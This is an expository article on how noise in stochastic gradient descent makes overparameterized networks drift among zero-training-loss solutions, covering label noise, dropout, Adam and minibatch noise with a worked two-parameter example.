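# How SGD drifts among zero-training-loss solutions, and whether the drift selects what a network learns

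## What are zero-loss solutions, and why must something choose among them?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the function reproduce a set of examples, each of which pairs an input with a target output. The loss measures the mismatch between the network's predictions and the targets. Most of the mathematics on this subject assumes the squared loss, which is half the squared difference between prediction and target, averaged over the examples. The gradient is the vector of the loss's derivatives with respect to the parameters, and it points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters in the opposite direction by subtracting the gradient times a small number, the learning rate η. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) saves computation by estimating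 the gradient at each step from a small random batch of the examples.

An overparameterized network has more parameters than training examples. It can usually fit every example exactly, which is called interpolation, and infinitely many parameter settings do this. These settings form the zero-loss set. Plain gradient descent stops there because the gradient is zero, but Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024) point out in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* that a noisy version of the algorithm may keep moving. Slow, directed movement along the zero-loss set is called drift. It matters because solutions that fit the training data equally well can give different outputs on all other inputs.

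### The size of the zero-loss set

A network fits an example exactly when its output on that input equals the target, which gives one equation in the parameters. Fitting n examples with D parameters therefore means solving n equations in D unknowns. In three-dimensional space, one equation typically defines a surface and two define a curve, so each equation removes one dimension. By the same reasoning, the zero-loss set should have dimension D − n.

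The count is exact when the equations are independent to first order. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) expresses this condition using the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the n outputs with respect to the D parameters. If this matrix has rank n at every zero-loss point, meaning that no example's derivatives are a linear combination of the others', then by the preimage theorem the zero-loss set is a manifold of dimension D − n. A manifold is a set that looks like flat space of a fixed dimension near each point, as a smooth curve or surface does.

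The condition can fail. Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, and its output uv should be 0. The solutions are the two coordinate axes. At the origin, where the axes cross, both derivatives of uv are zero and the set is not a smooth curve. Such points are called *singular*. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes the solution sets of neural networks as continuous structures that may well be singular, since many parameter settings produce the same function.

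Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that if the network's output varies smoothly with its parameters, the zero-loss set either is already a manifold of dimension D − n or becomes one after an arbitrarily small change to the targets. If each example has several outputs, each output counts as a separate equation. The theorem allows the set to be empty, so Cooper also showed by construction that a feedforward network whose last hidden layer has at least n neurons can fit any n distinct inputs, provided its activation function (the nonlinear function each neuron applies) is of a suitable smooth, rectified type.

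The theorem does not cover the most common activation function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a kink there. Shalova and colleagues therefore restrict their analysis to regions of parameter space where the loss is smooth. Whether the rank condition holds in these regions depends on the network's size. In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023) varied the degree of overparameterization in experiments and found an abrupt change between networks where most regions have a full-rank Jacobian and networks where many do not.

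A ReLU network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output has 1,200 parameters: 1,000 incoming weights, 100 biases and 100 outgoing weights. If it fits 50 examples exactly and the rank condition holds, its solutions form a set of dimension 1,150. Pretraining a large language model differs from this example because it usually uses more tokens than the model has parameters, and because the cross-entropy loss approaches zero only as the outputs grow without bound. Fine-tuning on a small data set more closely resembles the example.

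The second derivatives of the loss describe how steeply it rises around a solution. They form a D × D matrix, the Hessian, and its eigenvalues give the curvature in D perpendicular directions. Write gᵢ for the vector of derivatives of the output fᵢ on example i, and yᵢ for the target. Under the squared loss the Hessian is

H = (1/n) Σᵢ [ gᵢgᵢᵀ + (fᵢ − yᵢ) ∇²fᵢ ].

At a zero-loss solution every error fᵢ − yᵢ is zero, so only the first term of the Hessian remains. That term is a sum of n rank-one matrices, so under the rank condition the Hessian has n positive eigenvalues and D − n zero eigenvalues, as Cooper proved. The directions with zero eigenvalues run along the zero-loss set, and those with positive eigenvalues lead away from it. Sharpness here means the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. At a zero-loss solution it equals the average of |gᵢ|², so when a solution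 is flat (has low sharpness), small changes to the parameters barely change the training outputs.

### A model with two features

A model with two parameters, u1 and u2, shows why the choice matters. It predicts w1x1 + w2x2 from an input (x1, x2), where w1 = u1² and w2 = u2². This is a diagonal linear network. Li and colleagues analyse a larger version in which each coefficient is a difference of two squares. The two-parameter model has a single training example, with input (1, 2) and target 2.

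Fitting that example requires u1² + 2u2² = 2, which is an ellipse that crosses the u1 axis at ±√2 and the u2 axis at ±1. The dimension count gives 2 − 1 = 1, the dimension of a curve. The rank condition holds everywhere on the ellipse because the derivatives of the prediction, 2u1 and 4u2, are both zero only at the origin, which is not on the ellipse.

On the new input (1, 0), the model predicts w1². At the point (√2, 0) it relies entirely on the first feature and predicts 2. At (0, 1) it relies entirely on the second and predicts 0. Between these points it mixes the two features, and every prediction from 0 to 2 occurs somewhere on the ellipse. The training loss is zero at all of these points, so it can't be used to determine which prediction is right. Similarly, it would not distinguish between two goals that produce identical behaviour on all training data.

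Training ends at only one zero-loss solution. Without noise and with very small steps, the starting point determines which one. The two gradient components are (f − 2)·2u1 and (f − 2)·4u2, where f is the current prediction on the training input. The second parameter therefore grows or shrinks at twice the relative rate of the first, so u2 stays proportional to u1². Starting from (0.1, 0.1), training reaches the ellipse at w1 ≈ 0.10 and w2 ≈ 0.95. Starting from (1, 0.1), it reaches the ellipse at w1 ≈ 1.93 and w2 ≈ 0.04. The two trained models fit the training example equally well but predict 0.10 and 1.93 on the new input.

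### Movement that leaves the function alone

Some movements along a zero-loss set leave the network's predictions unchanged. For example, a model that predicts uvx, trained on the input 1 with target 1, has zero loss wherever uv = 1, which is a hyperbola with two separate branches. Moving along one branch from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) keeps uv at 1, so the prediction on every input stays the same. But the sharpness, which is u² + v² in this model, rises from 2 to about 100.

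Real networks have many such directions. Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, notes that in networks with leaky ReLU (a variant of ReLU that scales negative numbers down instead of setting them to zero), multiplying all of a hidden layer's parameters by a positive factor and dividing the next layer's weights by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this rescaling works for each neuron separately, so at least 100 of the 1,150 dimensions in the example above come from rescaling alone.

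By contrast, no rescaling is possible on the ellipse of the two-feature model. Flipping the sign of u1 or u2 preserves the function, but any continuous movement within one quadrant shifts reliance from one feature to the other. Because drift can change the parameters with or without changing the function, evidence that the parameters moved, or that sharpness fell, does not yet establish that the network's behaviour on new inputs changed.

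### What the landscape theorems prove

Much of the early theory of zero-loss sets addressed a different problem, that training might never reach them. A network's loss is not convex, so gradient descent could in principle settle in a local minimum far above zero. The theorems that address this problem use sublevel sets, where the sublevel set at height c contains all parameter settings whose loss is at most c. A connected piece of this set that contains no global minimum is called a spurious valley, and any path out of it must rise above loss c.

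Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, proved that the training loss on n examples has no spurious valleys if the network has one hidden layer of at least n neurons and a continuous activation function. This means that from any starting point, some path leads to a global minimum without the loss ever rising. With n hidden neurons, the hidden representations of the n examples can be made linearly independent, and the network can then fit the examples by adjusting only its outgoing weights, which is a convex problem. The proof depends on the number of examples being finite. For the expected loss over a whole population of inputs, Venturi and colleagues constructed data distributions that give ReLU and sigmoid networks of any width arbitrarily bad spurious valleys. They warned that the finite-sample argument bypasses the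 structure that is probably more relevant to performance on new inputs.

Nguyen extended the result to deep networks in 2019. If one hidden layer has at least n neurons, the layers after it grow steadily narrower, and the activation function is of the leaky-ReLU type, the loss again has no bad valleys. If the first hidden layer has at least 2n neurons, every sublevel set is also connected, so all global minima lie in a single valley. For plain ReLU, the proof needs these widths in every hidden layer.

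*A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) then lowered the number of neurons required for connectedness from 2n to n + 1, where n is the number of training examples. With n + 1 neurons, at least one neuron's outputs on the training data are a linear combination of the other neurons' outputs. The proof gradually shifts that neuron's outgoing weights onto the others, which keeps the training predictions fixed. Once the neuron has no outgoing weight left, its incoming weights can change freely without affecting the network's function. Repeating these steps makes one solution's first layer match the other's. Shifting the outgoing weights does generally change the function away from the training data, because the linear combination generally holds only on the training inputs.

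The same note shows that the global minima can be disconnected at width n. This happens when a two-layer network with n or fewer hidden neurons can fit the data, and as many examples as there are hidden neurons have linearly independent target vectors (which requires at least as many outputs as hidden neurons). The matrix of hidden outputs on those examples must then be invertible at every solution. Swapping two hidden neurons gives another solution but reverses the sign of the matrix's determinant. Any continuous path between the two solutions must therefore pass through a point where the determinant is zero, which cannot be a solution. The two solutions compute the same function, so this kind of disconnection need not make any function unreachable.

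With a million training images, the n + 1 condition requires a layer of more than a million neurons. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2020) distinguishes "very wide" networks, whose layers are wider than n, from mildly overparameterized ones, which are closer to practice and have a parameter count proportional to n and a width proportional to its square root. In mildly overparameterized networks, the zero-loss set is generically still a manifold, but it may have several pieces. Some evidence suggests that the wide-network theorems require more width than a favorable loss landscape needs. The ReLU neurons of a mildly overparameterized network divide its parameter space into regions, and Karhadkar and colleagues proved that most of these regions contain no bad local minima. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) starts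 from the narrowest two-layer network that can reach zero loss, assumes that its solution is unique apart from the order of the neurons, and works out how the flat pieces of any wider network's minima connect. For two-layer ReLU networks with one-dimensional inputs, *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and $\ell_2$-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) finds that the connectivity of the global minima changes in distinct phases as the width grows.

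Experiments support this. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) recounts the 2018 discovery that curves of almost constant training and test loss connect the minima of neural networks. The choice among solutions can still matter when test loss barely changes, because test loss is an average, usually over inputs from the same source as the training data. Two networks with the same test loss can disagree on individual inputs, and they can disagree more widely on kinds of input that appear in neither the training set nor the test set, such as (1, 0) for the two-feature model.

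None of these theorems identifies the solution that SGD reaches. Nguyen gives an example of a function with connected sublevel sets on which gradient descent, from a bad starting point, diverges to infinity without approaching the minimum. Venturi and colleagues state that their results are not informative about the performance of gradient descent. Even when training reaches zero loss, the theorems do not distinguish among the zero-loss solutions. *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) argues that this leaves out what matters for generalization, because the minima that generalize well are a structured part of the set.

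Connectedness does limit where drift can go. Li and colleagues observe that, at a small learning rate η, jumping from one basin of the loss to another should take a number of steps that grows like exp(1/η). Ignoring constants, that is about 10⁴³ steps for η = 0.01, so SGD effectively stays on the first connected piece of the zero-loss set it reaches. The gradient of the full loss is zero everywhere on that piece, so any further movement has to come from the noise in the training steps or from their finite size.

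## How does label noise move a network that already fits its data?

Label noise keeps the training steps from vanishing after a network has fitted its data. At each step, the algorithm picks an example i, adds a fresh random error ε to its target, and takes a gradient step towards the altered target:

θ ← θ − η (fᵢ − yᵢ − ε) gᵢ.

Here θ is the vector of all parameters, and gᵢ is again the vector of derivatives of the output fᵢ. Suppose ε equals +δ or −δ with equal probability. At a zero-loss solution fᵢ equals yᵢ, so the step is ηεgᵢ, and the parameters move even though the gradient of the full loss is zero. In the terms of *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the zero-loss set is generally not an absorbing state (one that a random process can enter but never leave).

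The label errors have to be redrawn at each step, because an overparameterized network can fit fixed errors exactly, and its steps then vanish just as they would with correct labels. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, describe an equivalent setup without injected noise, in which ordinary SGD runs on a data set that contains every example twice, once with the target yᵢ + δ and once with yᵢ − δ. No function can match both targets, so the steps never vanish, although the best compromise is still to predict yᵢ.

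### Kicks off the zero-loss set

The random kicks average to zero because ε does. Their typical size differs between directions, however, and the noise covariance records these differences. This matrix is the average of the noise vector multiplied by its own transpose. At a zero-loss solution the noise vector is εgᵢ, so the covariance is

C = (δ²/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ = δ²H.

The second equality holds because only the gᵢgᵢᵀ term of the Hessian remains at such a solution. The noise covariance and the Hessian both depend on how strongly the training outputs respond to changes in the parameters. In a direction where the curvature is h, the noise has variance δ²h. The curvature is zero along the zero-loss set, so the noise pushes the parameters only off the set, not along it.

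The gradient then pulls the parameters back. Let z be their displacement from the set in a direction with curvature h. One step changes it to

(1 − ηh)z + ηδ√h · ζ,

where ζ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. A process that combines random kicks with a pull proportional to the displacement is an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process (strictly speaking, the name belongs to the continuous-time version). It settles into a steady state in which the kicks add as much variance as the pull removes. If v is the variance of z in that state, then

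v = (1 − ηh)²v + η²δ²h, which gives v = ηδ²/(2 − ηh).

When ηh is small, v is about ηδ²/2, which does not depend on the curvature. The noise kicks the parameters harder in steep directions, but the gradient also pulls them back harder. The parameters therefore fluctuate by the same amount in every direction that leads off the set, and the argument of Blanc and colleagues depends on this. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, the typical displacement in each of these directions is 0.035.

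### From fluctuation to drift

Picture the zero-loss set as the floor of a valley, where s is the position along the floor and z is the distance from it. If the walls have curvature h(s), the loss is ½h(s)z². Its derivative across the valley is h(s)z, which averages to zero because z does. Its derivative along the valley is ½h′(s)z², which does not average to zero because z² is never negative. If the valley narrows as s increases, the downhill direction on both walls points slightly back towards the wider part. Replacing z² by its average, ηδ²/2, and multiplying by the learning rate gives the average movement per step:

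−¼ η²δ² h′(s).

A real network has many directions that lead off the zero-loss set, and their contributions add up. The sum of their curvatures is the trace of the Hessian, so the average step along the set is

−¼ η²δ² P∇(tr H),

where P keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the set. This is gradient descent on the sharpness, confined to the zero-loss set. Sharpness is therefore an implicit regularizer here: training reduces it although it appears nowhere in the loss. The second-order term also acts across the valley, but there the restoring pull balances it. Along the floor nothing opposes the small pushes, so they accumulate.

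Chance has little influence on the path. Once a kick has displaced the parameters, gᵢ is slightly different, so the next kick can have a small component along the set. These components have random signs and a size of roughly η^1.5, so after 1/η² steps they add up to only about √η. Over the same steps, the systematic pushes add up to a distance that does not shrink with η.

### Two time scales

While the network is fitting its data, each step moves the parameters a distance proportional to η, so fitting takes on the order of 1/η steps. The fluctuation takes a similar time to build up, about 1/(ηh) steps in a direction with curvature h. The drift moves the parameters a distance proportional to only η² per step, so it needs on the order of 1/η² steps to change the solution appreciably. Li and colleagues therefore divide training into two phases, fitting and then drift. Dividing the learning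 rate by 10 makes fitting 10 times slower and the drift 100 times slower. The drift also slows in proportion to the batch size B, because the average of B independent label errors has variance δ²/B.

Blanc and colleagues observed the slower phase in a two-layer ReLU network trained on one-dimensional data. They measured the length of the network's curve through the data points. Without label noise, training converged to a curve of length 5.2. With label noise, the loss first fell close to zero, and the length then fell to about 4.3 over a much longer period. They also trained a model to recover a matrix from linear measurements. The training error again vanished quickly, and the test error followed on a time scale proportional to 1/η², as the theory predicts.

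### The drift in the two-feature model

On the two-feature model's ellipse of solutions, the Hessian has a single nonzero eigenvalue, |g|² = 4u1² + 16u2². This eigenvalue is the sharpness. It equals 4(w1 + 4w2) and falls steadily from 16 at w = (0, 1) to 8 at w = (2, 0), so label noise should move the model from the second feature to the first.

The update rule confirms this directly. Write ρ for the noisy error f − 2 − ε. One training step multiplies u1 by 1 − 2ηρ and u2 by 1 − 4ηρ. Very small steps without noise leave the ratio u1²/u2 constant, but a step of finite size multiplies it by

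(1 − 2ηρ)² / (1 − 4ηρ) = 1 + 4η²ρ² / (1 − 4ηρ).

The terms proportional to η cancel, and the remaining term is positive for either sign of ρ, as long as 4ηρ is below 1. Suppose the model is on the ellipse, with η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5. The ratio is multiplied by 1.01²/1.02 if the noise raises the target and by 0.99²/0.98 if the noise lowers it. Both factors are about 1.0001, so the model shifts slightly towards the first feature in either case.

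From a start at u1 = u2 = 0.01, the model takes roughly 100 steps to fit the training example, and it reaches the ellipse at about w1 = 0.01. The ratio u1²/u2 is then 0.01. At w1 = 1.9 it is 8.5. It therefore has to grow about 850-fold at 0.01% per step, which takes about 67,400 steps. As a differential equation, with t equal to η² times the number of steps, the same calculation reads

dw1/dt = 8δ² w1(2 − w1) / (4 − w1).

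Solving this equation for η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5 gives the following course:

| Steps after fitting | w1, the prediction on (1, 0) | w2 | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 15.96 |
| 23,300 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 15.6 |
| 40,500 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 14 |
| 49,500 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 57,000 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 67,400 | 1.9 | 0.05 | 8.4 |

The drift starts slowly because its speed is proportional to w1 when w1 is small. Even halfway, at w1 = 1, a single kick is about 400 times as large as the average movement per step along the ellipse. The training output changes little during the drift. Its average stays within 0.01 of the target of 2, and its standard deviation falls from about 0.15 to 0.10. Over the same period, the prediction on (1, 0) rises from 0.01 to 1.9.

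In this model, the fitting phase favours the second feature when both parameters start out small and equal. The drift favours the first feature, even though it has the smaller input and needs the larger coefficient, because the second adds twice as much sharpness for the same contribution to the training output.

The same mechanism can leave the function unchanged. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) analyses the uvx model, whose solutions lie on the hyperbola uv = 1, under Gaussian label noise of variance σ². Each step multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²ρ², where η is the learning rate and ρ is the error. Without noise, and below a critical learning rate, the error dies out and the imbalance stops changing. Persistent noise keeps shrinking the imbalance, by an average fraction of about η²σ²/(1 − η) per step near the balanced solution u = v = 1. If the learning rate is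 small enough for training to be stable at (10, 0.1), the parameters drift from there towards (1, 1), which lowers the sharpness but leaves every prediction almost the same. Hofmann's simulations at four noise levels between 0.01 and 0.08 closely matched the formula.

### A local theorem

The derivation above holds one point of the zero-loss set fixed and averages over a fluctuation around it, but the drift keeps moving that point. Blanc and colleagues made the argument rigorous for a short stretch of training. They assume the squared loss, a model with bounded derivatives up to third order, and bounded label noise that is independent at each step and has unit variance. Their theorem covers networks of any width, depth and connectivity. They treat everything except η as a constant, including the number of parameters and examples.

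Suppose training starts within η^0.5 of a zero-loss solution θ*. If the sharpness has a nonzero slope along the zero-loss set at θ*, then after η^−1.6 steps the parameters have almost certainly moved away by at least a constant times η^0.4, and the sharpness has fallen by an amount of the same order. If the slope is zero, the parameters almost certainly stay within η^0.44 of θ* for that long. The exponents agree with the derivation, since moving η² per step for η^−1.6 steps covers a distance of η^0.4.

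This distance shrinks to zero as the learning rate does. At η = 0.0001, ignoring constants, the theorem covers about 2.5 million steps but a movement of only 0.025. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, object that the guaranteed movement is too small to affect the model's predictions. Extending the result by applying it repeatedly is also difficult, because the learning rate and the number of steps have to suit the ratio between the largest and smallest nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian, and this ratio can grow as the parameters move.

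The informal version of the theorem is also stronger than the formal one. In the informal version, the parameters come to rest only at local minima of the sharpness. The formal version requires only that the sharpness have zero slope, which is also true at local maxima. In the two-feature model, the sharpness is maximal at (0, 1), but if u1 is exactly zero it stays zero, because each step only multiplies it by a factor. If u1 starts slightly away from zero, the model leaves this point over about 1/η² steps, which is longer than the theorem covers.

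### A regularized loss for larger steps

Damian and colleagues extended the analysis to long training runs and larger learning rates. They proved that SGD with label noise approaches a stationary point of a regularized loss, L + λR, where

R = −(1/2η) tr log(1 − ηH/2) and λ = ηδ²/B.

The logarithm is a matrix logarithm, so an eigenvalue h of the Hessian contributes −(1/2η) log(1 − ηh/2) to R. For small ηh this is approximately h/4, which agrees with the factor of ¼ in the drift. The exact expression comes from keeping the full steady-state variance ηδ²/(2 − ηh) instead of replacing it with ηδ²/2. This strengthens the push against an eigenvalue h by a factor of 1/(1 − ηh/2), which is 2 when ηh = 1 and 10 when ηh = 1.8. Near the stability limit h = 2/η, the largest eigenvalue dominates R, so large learning rates especially penalize the steepest direction.

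In the two-feature model with η = 0.01, the factor is 1.09 at the sharp end of the ellipse and 1.04 at the flat end. Moving from w1 = 0.01 to 1.9 then takes about 62,800 steps, about 7% fewer than the 67,400 given by the small-step formula. Hofmann's factor of 1/(1 − η) is the same correction, because the sharpness at his balanced solution is 2.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The model's outputs, their gradients and their second derivatives all change at a bounded rate.
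- The learning rate stays below the stability limit by a fixed margin.
- Near the zero-loss set, the loss is at most a constant times |∇L|^(1+p) for some p between 0 and ½, which rules out regions where the gradient nearly vanishes while the loss is still positive.
- Training starts close to an approximate zero-loss solution.

The proof compares the training path with gradient descent on the regularized loss L + λR. Over a limited stretch, the two differ by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck fluctuation and a smaller error. The comparison then restarts from a new reference point, which avoids the problem with repeating the local theorem. Each stretch lowers the regularized loss by at least a fixed amount unless the parameters are already close to a stationary point. Because the total decrease can only be of order λ, the parameters must get close to a stationary point within a limited number of stretches.

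The theorem guarantees that the parameters come close to a stationary point of the rescaled loss L/λ + R at some time within a polynomial number of steps. Because λ is small, almost any zero-loss solution would count as nearly stationary without the rescaling, and the theorem would show nothing about the regularizer. But a stationary point can be a saddle or a maximum, and the theorem does not describe which path the parameters take along the zero-loss set.

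Damian and colleagues also cover classification with the logistic loss, which normally has no minimum at finite outputs. If each label flips with probability p at each step, the expected loss has its minimum at a finite output, log((1 − p)/p), which is about 1.4 for p = 0.2, because a confident prediction incurs a large loss whenever the label flips. At this minimum the noise covariance is again proportional to the Hessian, so the same argument applies. In their experiments, an image classifier trained with such flips also moved to flatter solutions.

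### The limiting equation

Li and colleagues derived an equation for the path. They let η shrink to zero while the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/η², so that the total movement stays finite. Their method builds on Katzenberger's 1991 theorem on random processes with a strong pull towards a manifold.

For any point θ near the zero-loss set, let Φ(θ) be the solution that gradient descent would reach from θ with infinitely small steps and no noise. The main idea is to track Φ(θ) instead of θ. Moving along the negative gradient does not change Φ(θ), so the large, fast pull towards the set drops out of the calculation. A noise step n changes Φ(θ) by ∂Φ[n] + ½∂²Φ[n, n], up to higher-order terms. The first term averages to zero, but the second has an average proportional to η², which adds up to a finite movement over 1/η² steps.

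In the two-feature model, small noiseless steps keep the ratio u1²/u2 constant, so Φ takes every point in a quadrant to the point on the ellipse with the same ratio. The calculation above of how the ratio grows is Katzenberger's method in its simplest form.

Katzenberger's theorem did not express the derivatives of Φ in terms of the loss. Li and colleagues found these expressions. On the zero-loss set, ∂Φ is the projection P, and ∂²Φ depends on the second and third derivatives of the loss. The resulting equation is valid for any noise covariance and generally has both a random and a systematic part. When the covariance is δ²H, the random part disappears, leaving

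dθ/dt = −¼ δ² P∇(tr H), with t = η² × steps.

This is the same drift as in the informal derivation, now proved for the whole path up to any fixed time t. Li and colleagues used this to prove that label noise can recover sparse linear functions. A result about a short stretch of training would not have been enough for that proof.

The theorem requires the loss to be three times continuously differentiable and the zero-loss set to be a manifold on which the Hessian has constant rank. Training must start in a neighbourhood from which noiseless gradient descent leads to this manifold, and the limiting path must stay in that neighbourhood. The two-feature model meets these conditions, since its Hessian has rank 1 everywhere on the ellipse and noiseless gradient descent reaches the ellipse from every starting point with both parameters nonzero. A ReLU network violates the smoothness condition wherever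 a neuron's input is zero. The theorem describes the limit η → 0 and does not bound the error at a particular learning rate, so simulations or finite-step results such as Hofmann's are needed to check whether the limit is a good approximation in practice.

### Isotropic noise

This result requires the noise covariance to be proportional to the Hessian. Isotropic noise has the same variance in all directions, as when the algorithm adds independent Gaussian noise to each component of the gradient. It therefore also pushes the parameters along the zero-loss set, where no gradient opposes it. The parameters wander randomly along the set and move an appreciable distance in about 1/η² steps, the same number that the drift takes under label noise.

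Isotropic noise also produces a systematic push, but it reduces a different quantity. The kicks are no larger in steep directions, so the pull confines the parameters more tightly there. With unit noise variance, the variance of the displacement is about η/(2h), so the push along the valley is proportional to h′/h, the slope of log h. Li and colleagues showed that, in the general case, the push reduces the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues, which can rank solutions differently from the sharpness. For example, curvatures of 1 and 9 have a sum of 10 and a product of 9, while curvatures of 4 and 4 have a sum of 8 and a product of 16, so label noise would favour the second pair and isotropic noise the first.

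On the ellipse of the two-feature model there is only one nonzero eigenvalue, so both measures are lowest at w = (2, 0). Label noise moves the model towards that end and keeps it there. Under weak isotropic noise, the model instead keeps wandering around the ellipse, and in the long run the time it spends near a point is proportional to 1/√h. It is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely to be in a stretch of the ellipse at the flat end, where h is 8, as in a stretch of equal length at the sharp end, where h is 16.

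### Momentum and Adam

With momentum, each step also repeats a fraction β of the previous one. Damian and colleagues found that this multiplies the regularization strength λ by 1/(1 − β), which is 10 for the common value β = 0.9. In the small-step limit, the drift still reduces the sharpness.

Adam, the standard optimizer for large networks, changes the quantity that label noise reduces. It divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of that parameter's typical gradient size. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, proved that under label noise Adam reduces the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries. The proof assumes a small learning rate η and a running estimate that averages over about 1/η² steps. They also compared Adam and SGD on a two-parameter model whose solutions form a tilted ellipse, with label noise of ±0.5. SGD moved to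 the flattest solution, while Adam settled at one closer to a coordinate axis.

In the two-feature model, Adam's measure is 2|u1| + 4|u2|. It equals 4 at w = (0, 1) and about 2.8 at w = (2, 0), but it peaks between them at about 4.9, where w1 = 2/3. This peak lies between a model that starts at w1 = 0.01 and the flattest solution, so label noise should drive the model back towards w1 = 0 under Adam, even though it leads to w1 = 2 under SGD. The prediction on (1, 0) would then approach 0 with Adam and 2 with SGD, despite the same starting solution, training example and kind of noise.

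## Does ordinary minibatch noise produce the same drift?

Ordinary SGD is random even without label noise, because it draws its batches at random. Unlike label noise, however, this minibatch noise vanishes at a zero-loss solution. With a batch of one example, the step is −η(fᵢ − yᵢ)gᵢ. At a solution that fits every example exactly, each error fᵢ − yᵢ is zero, so the step is zero whichever example SGD draws. Damian and colleagues point out that minibatch SGD stays at any zero-loss solution it starts from, however badly that solution performs on new inputs.

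### Noise that shrinks with the loss

Minibatch noise fades well before training reaches the zero-loss set. With one example per batch, the average squared length of the gradient is the average of (fᵢ − yᵢ)²|gᵢ|², which is at most 2L times the largest |gᵢ|². Halving the loss therefore halves this bound on the noise variance.

Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part I*, shows that if the noise variance is at most proportional to the loss, SGD with a small fixed learning rate converges to a global minimum exponentially fast. Classical theory assumes only that the variance is bounded, in which case a fixed learning rate guarantees only that the loss falls to a level proportional to the learning rate, and convergence to zero requires shrinking the learning rate over time. The local version of Wojtowytsch's theorem also requires the squared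 gradient to be at least a constant multiple of the loss. A global version allows other local minima, but it relies on the noise eventually moving the parameters into a low-loss region, which Wojtowytsch warns may be too unlikely to observe in a realistic training run.

When minibatch SGD converges exponentially, it has little time to move along the zero-loss set. In *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) found that each minibatch step in the uvx model multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by 1 − η²g², where g is the derivative of the batch's loss with respect to the product uv. Hofmann's formula for label noise has the same form, with a different source of error. Label noise keeps shrinking the imbalance, but if g decays exponentially, the factors approach 1 so quickly that their product stays above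 zero, and the imbalance stops shrinking before it reaches zero.

The two-feature model shows how small the remaining movement is. It has only one example, so its batches never differ, but an error of a given size moves its parameters in the same way whatever caused it. Suppose the model is near the sharp end of the ellipse with an error of 0.5 and η = 0.01. Each step multiplies the error by about 0.84. Over all remaining steps, the ratio u1²/u2 grows by about 0.03%, whereas the label-noise drift increased it about 850-fold.

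### Faster and slower kinds of noise

Shalova and colleagues compared minibatch noise with several other kinds by writing each as a random change to the loss function. One of these comes from *dropout*, a common training method that sets randomly chosen neurons or inputs to zero at each step. If each value is multiplied by a random factor that is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise, the average input to the next layer stays the same, and the factor has variance σ² = p/(1 − p).

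Dropout changes the average loss. Applied to the inputs of the two-feature model, it multiplies the contributions w1 and 2w2 by independent random factors with mean 1 and variance σ². Averaging the squared loss over these factors gives

½(w1 + 2w2 − 2)² + ½σ²(w1² + 4w2²).

The second term does not vanish on the zero-loss set. Its gradient moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ησ² per step, so the solution changes noticeably after about 1/(ησ²) steps. Label noise adds only the constant ½σ² to the average loss, where σ² is now the variance of the label error. Because a constant has zero gradient, label noise changes the solution only through the fluctuations it causes, which takes about 1/(η²σ²) steps.

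The two kinds of noise also lead to different solutions. On the ellipse, the contributions w1 and 2w2 add up to 2, and the sum of their squares is lowest when they are equal. Weak dropout therefore moves the model to w = (1, 0.5), where it predicts 1 on the new input (1, 0), whereas label noise moves it to w = (2, 0), where it predicts 2. With η = 0.01 and σ² = 0.01 (dropping each input about 1% of the time), dropout takes about 9,600 steps on average to move w1 from 0.01 to 0.9. Label noise of the same variance would take about 1.2 million steps.

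Minibatch noise gives each example's loss a random weight with mean 1. The average is the original loss, so the noise causes no drift on the faster time scale. Drift on the slower time scale requires random parameter updates at the zero-loss solution, and there are none because every example's gradient is zero there. Shalova and colleagues proved that in the limit of small learning rates, the parameters do not move along the zero-loss set on either time scale. Their proof uses a slightly modified minibatch SGD in which each example enters the batch independently, so the batch size varies. They also showed that adding minibatch noise to dropout leaves dropout's regularizer unchanged, and that adding it to label noise changes only the strength of the drift.

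### When the noise persists

These results require the loss and every example's gradient to reach zero together. Several ordinary features of training prevent that.

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, equals −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. Wojtowytsch's results do not cover it because it never reaches zero at finite outputs. The noise still becomes very weak. In a two-class problem, 1 − p acts as the error. At p = 0.999, (1 − p)² is 10⁻⁶, while randomly flipping 20% of the labels produces an error variance of 0.16 at the best achievable solution. The gradient of the full loss also stays nonzero and keeps increasing the outputs, so a late change in a classifier need not come from noise.

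Minibatch noise stays much stronger when pretraining a language model, because different words can follow the same text, which keeps the loss well above zero. But this also means the model is not on a zero-loss set, so the theory of drift along such a set does not directly apply.

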